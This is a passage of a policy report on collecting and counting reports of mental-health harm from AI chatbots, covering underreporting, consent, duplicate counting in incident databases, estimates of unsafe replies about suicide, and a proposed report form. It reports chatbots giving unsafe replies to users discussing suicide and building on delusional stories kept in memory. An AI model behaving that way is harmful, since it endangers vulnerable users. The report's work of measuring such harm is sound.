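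Outside trials, it is nobody's job to ask users about harm. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad spoke to 131 adults, 39 teenagers and 30 professionals such as doctors, therapists and social workers. Most users said that if an app harmed them, they would just stop using it and probably delete it. They didn't know how to report harm, expected a report to make no difference, and thought it would be hard to make one while unwell. Some also took an app's failure personally, reasoning that it might work for someone else.

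Few participants had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and none named it unprompted as the place to report such harm. In a separate survey by the same research firm in 2024, only 14% of the public said they knew even a little about it. A report also brings no treatment or compensation, and Humphreys and colleagues compare making one to giving blood. A family that wants redress may go to a lawyer instead, and the regulator may never hear of the case.

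Participants were discussing mental health apps, which many considered harmless, and they described what they expected to do rather than what they had done. Still, most of the obstacles would apply to chatbots, and some have a simple remedy. Participants wanted one feedback channel inside the app, for good and bad experiences, with a link to the regulator for serious complaints. Many would also have accepted being asked occasionally whether the app was causing problems.

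Almost all (94%) of the experts consulted by Taher and colleagues agreed that therapy products could automatically collect patients' own ratings of their health, since people may be unwilling or unable to report risks. With chatbots, this would work better for depression than for delusions, because a deluded user may report feeling better than ever.

### Operators' reasons to count less

An operator with an easy reporting form will receive more complaints than a competitor that hides its form, so it will look more dangerous. Complaints also cost money to investigate. Some participants in Humphreys and colleagues' study assumed that developers would avoid negative feedback for this reason.

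The risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from reporting. Even with a no-fault notice, a report shows what the company knew and when. If it logged thirty similar delusions before a user died, the family's lawyers will ask why it didn't act sooner.

A regulator that collects its own reports can limit how often operators dismiss complaints. British law already lets the medical device regulator pass a report to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that considers the incident not serious must explain why, and must treat it as serious anyway if the regulator disagrees. An AI operator that could be overruled in this way would gain less by dismissing complaints.

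Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose that families and clinicians send a regulator 60 cases in a year, that the operator has logged 200, and that 12 cases are on both lists. The operator has recorded only 12 of the regulator's 60 cases, or 20%. If it recorded the same share of all cases, the total would be

200 / 0.20 = 1,000

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. But a death is more likely than a mild depression to appear on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher than 1,000.

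### Reports made without the user's consent

The woman's brother might attach screenshots he took from her phone while she was asleep. They could be the best evidence of what the chatbot told her, but they could also reveal her sex life, her opinion of her employer and a friend's abortion. The MHRA tells manufacturers to ask members of the public whether they agree to share their own details with the regulator, and to leave those fields blank if they refuse. This protects the brother, but he can't consent on his sister's behalf.

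The operator should therefore accept his report without the conversations. It can preserve them as soon as the report arrives and, once she has recovered, ask her permission to use them. Until then it shouldn't tell him what they contain, or even confirm that she has an account. Otherwise a controlling husband could learn what his wife had written by pretending to be worried about her.

If she refuses, the operator can still report the episode with her age group, the model version and the outcome. The cause is harder to judge without the conversations, but a rule that overrode her refusal would discourage other people from seeking help. A user who has died cannot consent, so the rule should specify who may release the conversations, such as a coroner, rather than leave the choice to an operator that the family may be about to sue.

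Au Yeung and colleagues raise the idea of secure conversation logs that would work like an aircraft's flight recorder, and acknowledge the serious privacy concerns. Keeping every conversation would expose hundreds of millions of people to leaks. Preserving a conversation only after a report is safer, but the operator will lose whatever the user has already deleted.

### When one entry describes thousands of people

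Public databases of AI incidents avoid some of these problems because they rely mainly on news stories, but their entries are hard to count because one may cover a single person and another thousands of users or chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues used twelve entries for 2025 to estimate 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* lists the death of one 16-year-old beside an entry about hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or dependence each week. Another entry concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that people allegedly created to promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors.

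Those two large entries account for nearly all of the estimate, but neither counts harmful conversations. One counts 10,000 chatbots, some of which may never have had a user. The other counts users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, some of whom may have received good answers. The lower figure of 10,014 is probably the 10,000 chatbots plus a few other cases.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, overcounts individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 and eight for 2024. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, three individual cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024. The monitor's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other. A death can therefore become a new entry when the family sues, and another when the company settles.

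The simplest safeguard is to ask how many people each report describes. A report about one identifiable person can go into the case count. A company's estimate about its users, or a journalist's article about a trend, belongs in a separate file, however many people it covers.

Press coverage also distorts the picture of which harms are common. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, covers 36 cases described in 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. Suicide was the outcome in 35 (57%) of the 61 articles with a coded outcome. Of the 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected, four (2%) described a suicide. Neither figure shows how often harm from a chatbot ends in suicide, because journalists favour deaths and people who died by suicide can't submit their own accounts to a support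 group.

The 57% also includes duplicates. The study's abstract describes it as a share of cases, but there were only 36 cases. The 61 coded outcomes must therefore be articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers would have been counted ten times.

The articles would make poor case reports for other reasons. Their main evidence was usually chat logs or screenshots, and only one of the 61 relied mainly on police or medical documents. Only four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation for what happened. Chung and colleagues treat the articles as evidence of how the media portray these harms, and leave open whether the harms happened as described. An operator could look for a case because of such an article, but shouldn't log one until the operator has contacted someone involved.

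### More unsafe conversations at a lower rate

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many unsafe conversations American users had, without relying on the databases. They first estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who live in the country.

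They then assumed that 0.15% of users discuss suicide or self-harm in a given week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. This gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 364,500 at the end. The yearly totals are roughly 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. Finally, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesirable replies, which they inferred from OpenAI's published test results. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

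| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an unsafe reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Unsafe share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure, in the last row, fell to 1.67 / 3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) On these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the number of unsafe conversations grew by 1.6 million. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether safeguards are improving and the total to know how many people still get a dangerous answer.

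The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The figure of 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, was also true in January 2024.
- American users resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide.
- People who use other chatbots discuss suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and get unsafe replies equally often.
- Web traffic shows how many people use each chatbot.
- Each user who discusses suicide in a given week has one such conversation.
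- ChatGPT's users kept the default model.
- GPT-4o's results also describe the models before it.
- Chatbots fail as often in ordinary conversations as in OpenAI's tests, which used challenging ones.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle than the test cases, 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. Assuming that other chatbots improved along with ChatGPT is also risky, because OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Character.AI is much smaller than ChatGPT but popular with teenagers, and its failure rate may have been quite different.

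The fall in the rate also comes from the researchers' inputs. They entered an unsafe share of 60% for 2024, and lowered it for 2025 only because OpenAI's tests of newer models gave better results. The estimate is useful for combining those results with the growth in use, but it can't confirm that real conversations became safer.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation allowed for the harm figures being wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 58.6% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% chance that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining 31.6%, at least one change was too small to classify. An operator could replace most of these assumptions with its own records.

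### What the report form should ask

The person reporting should have to answer only a few questions. Humphreys and colleagues' participants expected that developers would demand evidence such as screenshots, and saw this as a barrier. The operator can add the technical details itself:

| Field | Who fills it in | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the user, and a way to reply | Reporter | Shows what the reporter could have seen |
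| What happened, in their own words | Reporter | Lets someone reclassify the event later |
| When the first change appeared, and when it ended | Reporter | Separates a relapse from a continuing episode |
| Any current danger, treatment, hospital stay or lost days | Reporter | Decides the route and the deadline |
| Earlier illness, lost sleep, drugs and changes in medication | Reporter or clinician | Points to other causes |
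| Why they suspect the chatbot, and what happened when use stopped or resumed | Reporter | Keeps suspicion separate from the event |
| How many people the report describes, and who else has received it | Reporter | Exposes composite and duplicate reports |
| Permission to contact the user and read or share conversations | Reporter for their own details, user for the rest | Protects the user's privacy |
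| Product, model version and dates of use | Operator | Allows comparisons between versions |
| Memory settings, saved instructions, chosen character, and voice or text | Operator | Shows what shaped the replies |
| Hours and times of use | Operator | Gives a measure of exposure |
| Coded account number and linked reports | Operator | Prevents double counting |
| Route chosen, and the reason | Operator | Lets a regulator check the decision |

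Several of the questions for the reporter come from the experts Taher and colleagues consulted. They wanted Yellow Card reports on mental health products to cover how long the event lasted, how it affected the person, any new symptoms, and whether it made the person give up the therapy. Only the description of the event and a way to reply to the reporter should be compulsory. The operator can ask for the rest later, and urgent cases shouldn't wait for it.

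Memory settings belong on the form because the same model can answer the same question differently depending on what it has stored about the user. If a chatbot's memory contains months of talk about a secret mission, its next reply may build on that story even when the user only asks for help with an email.

The operator should copy these settings on the day the report arrives, since the user could switch memory off the next morning. If the report comes through a regulator, the operator may not know which account to check. The brother may know only that his sister "talks to ChatGPT", in which case the operator's half of the form would stay mostly empty until she agrees to identify her account.
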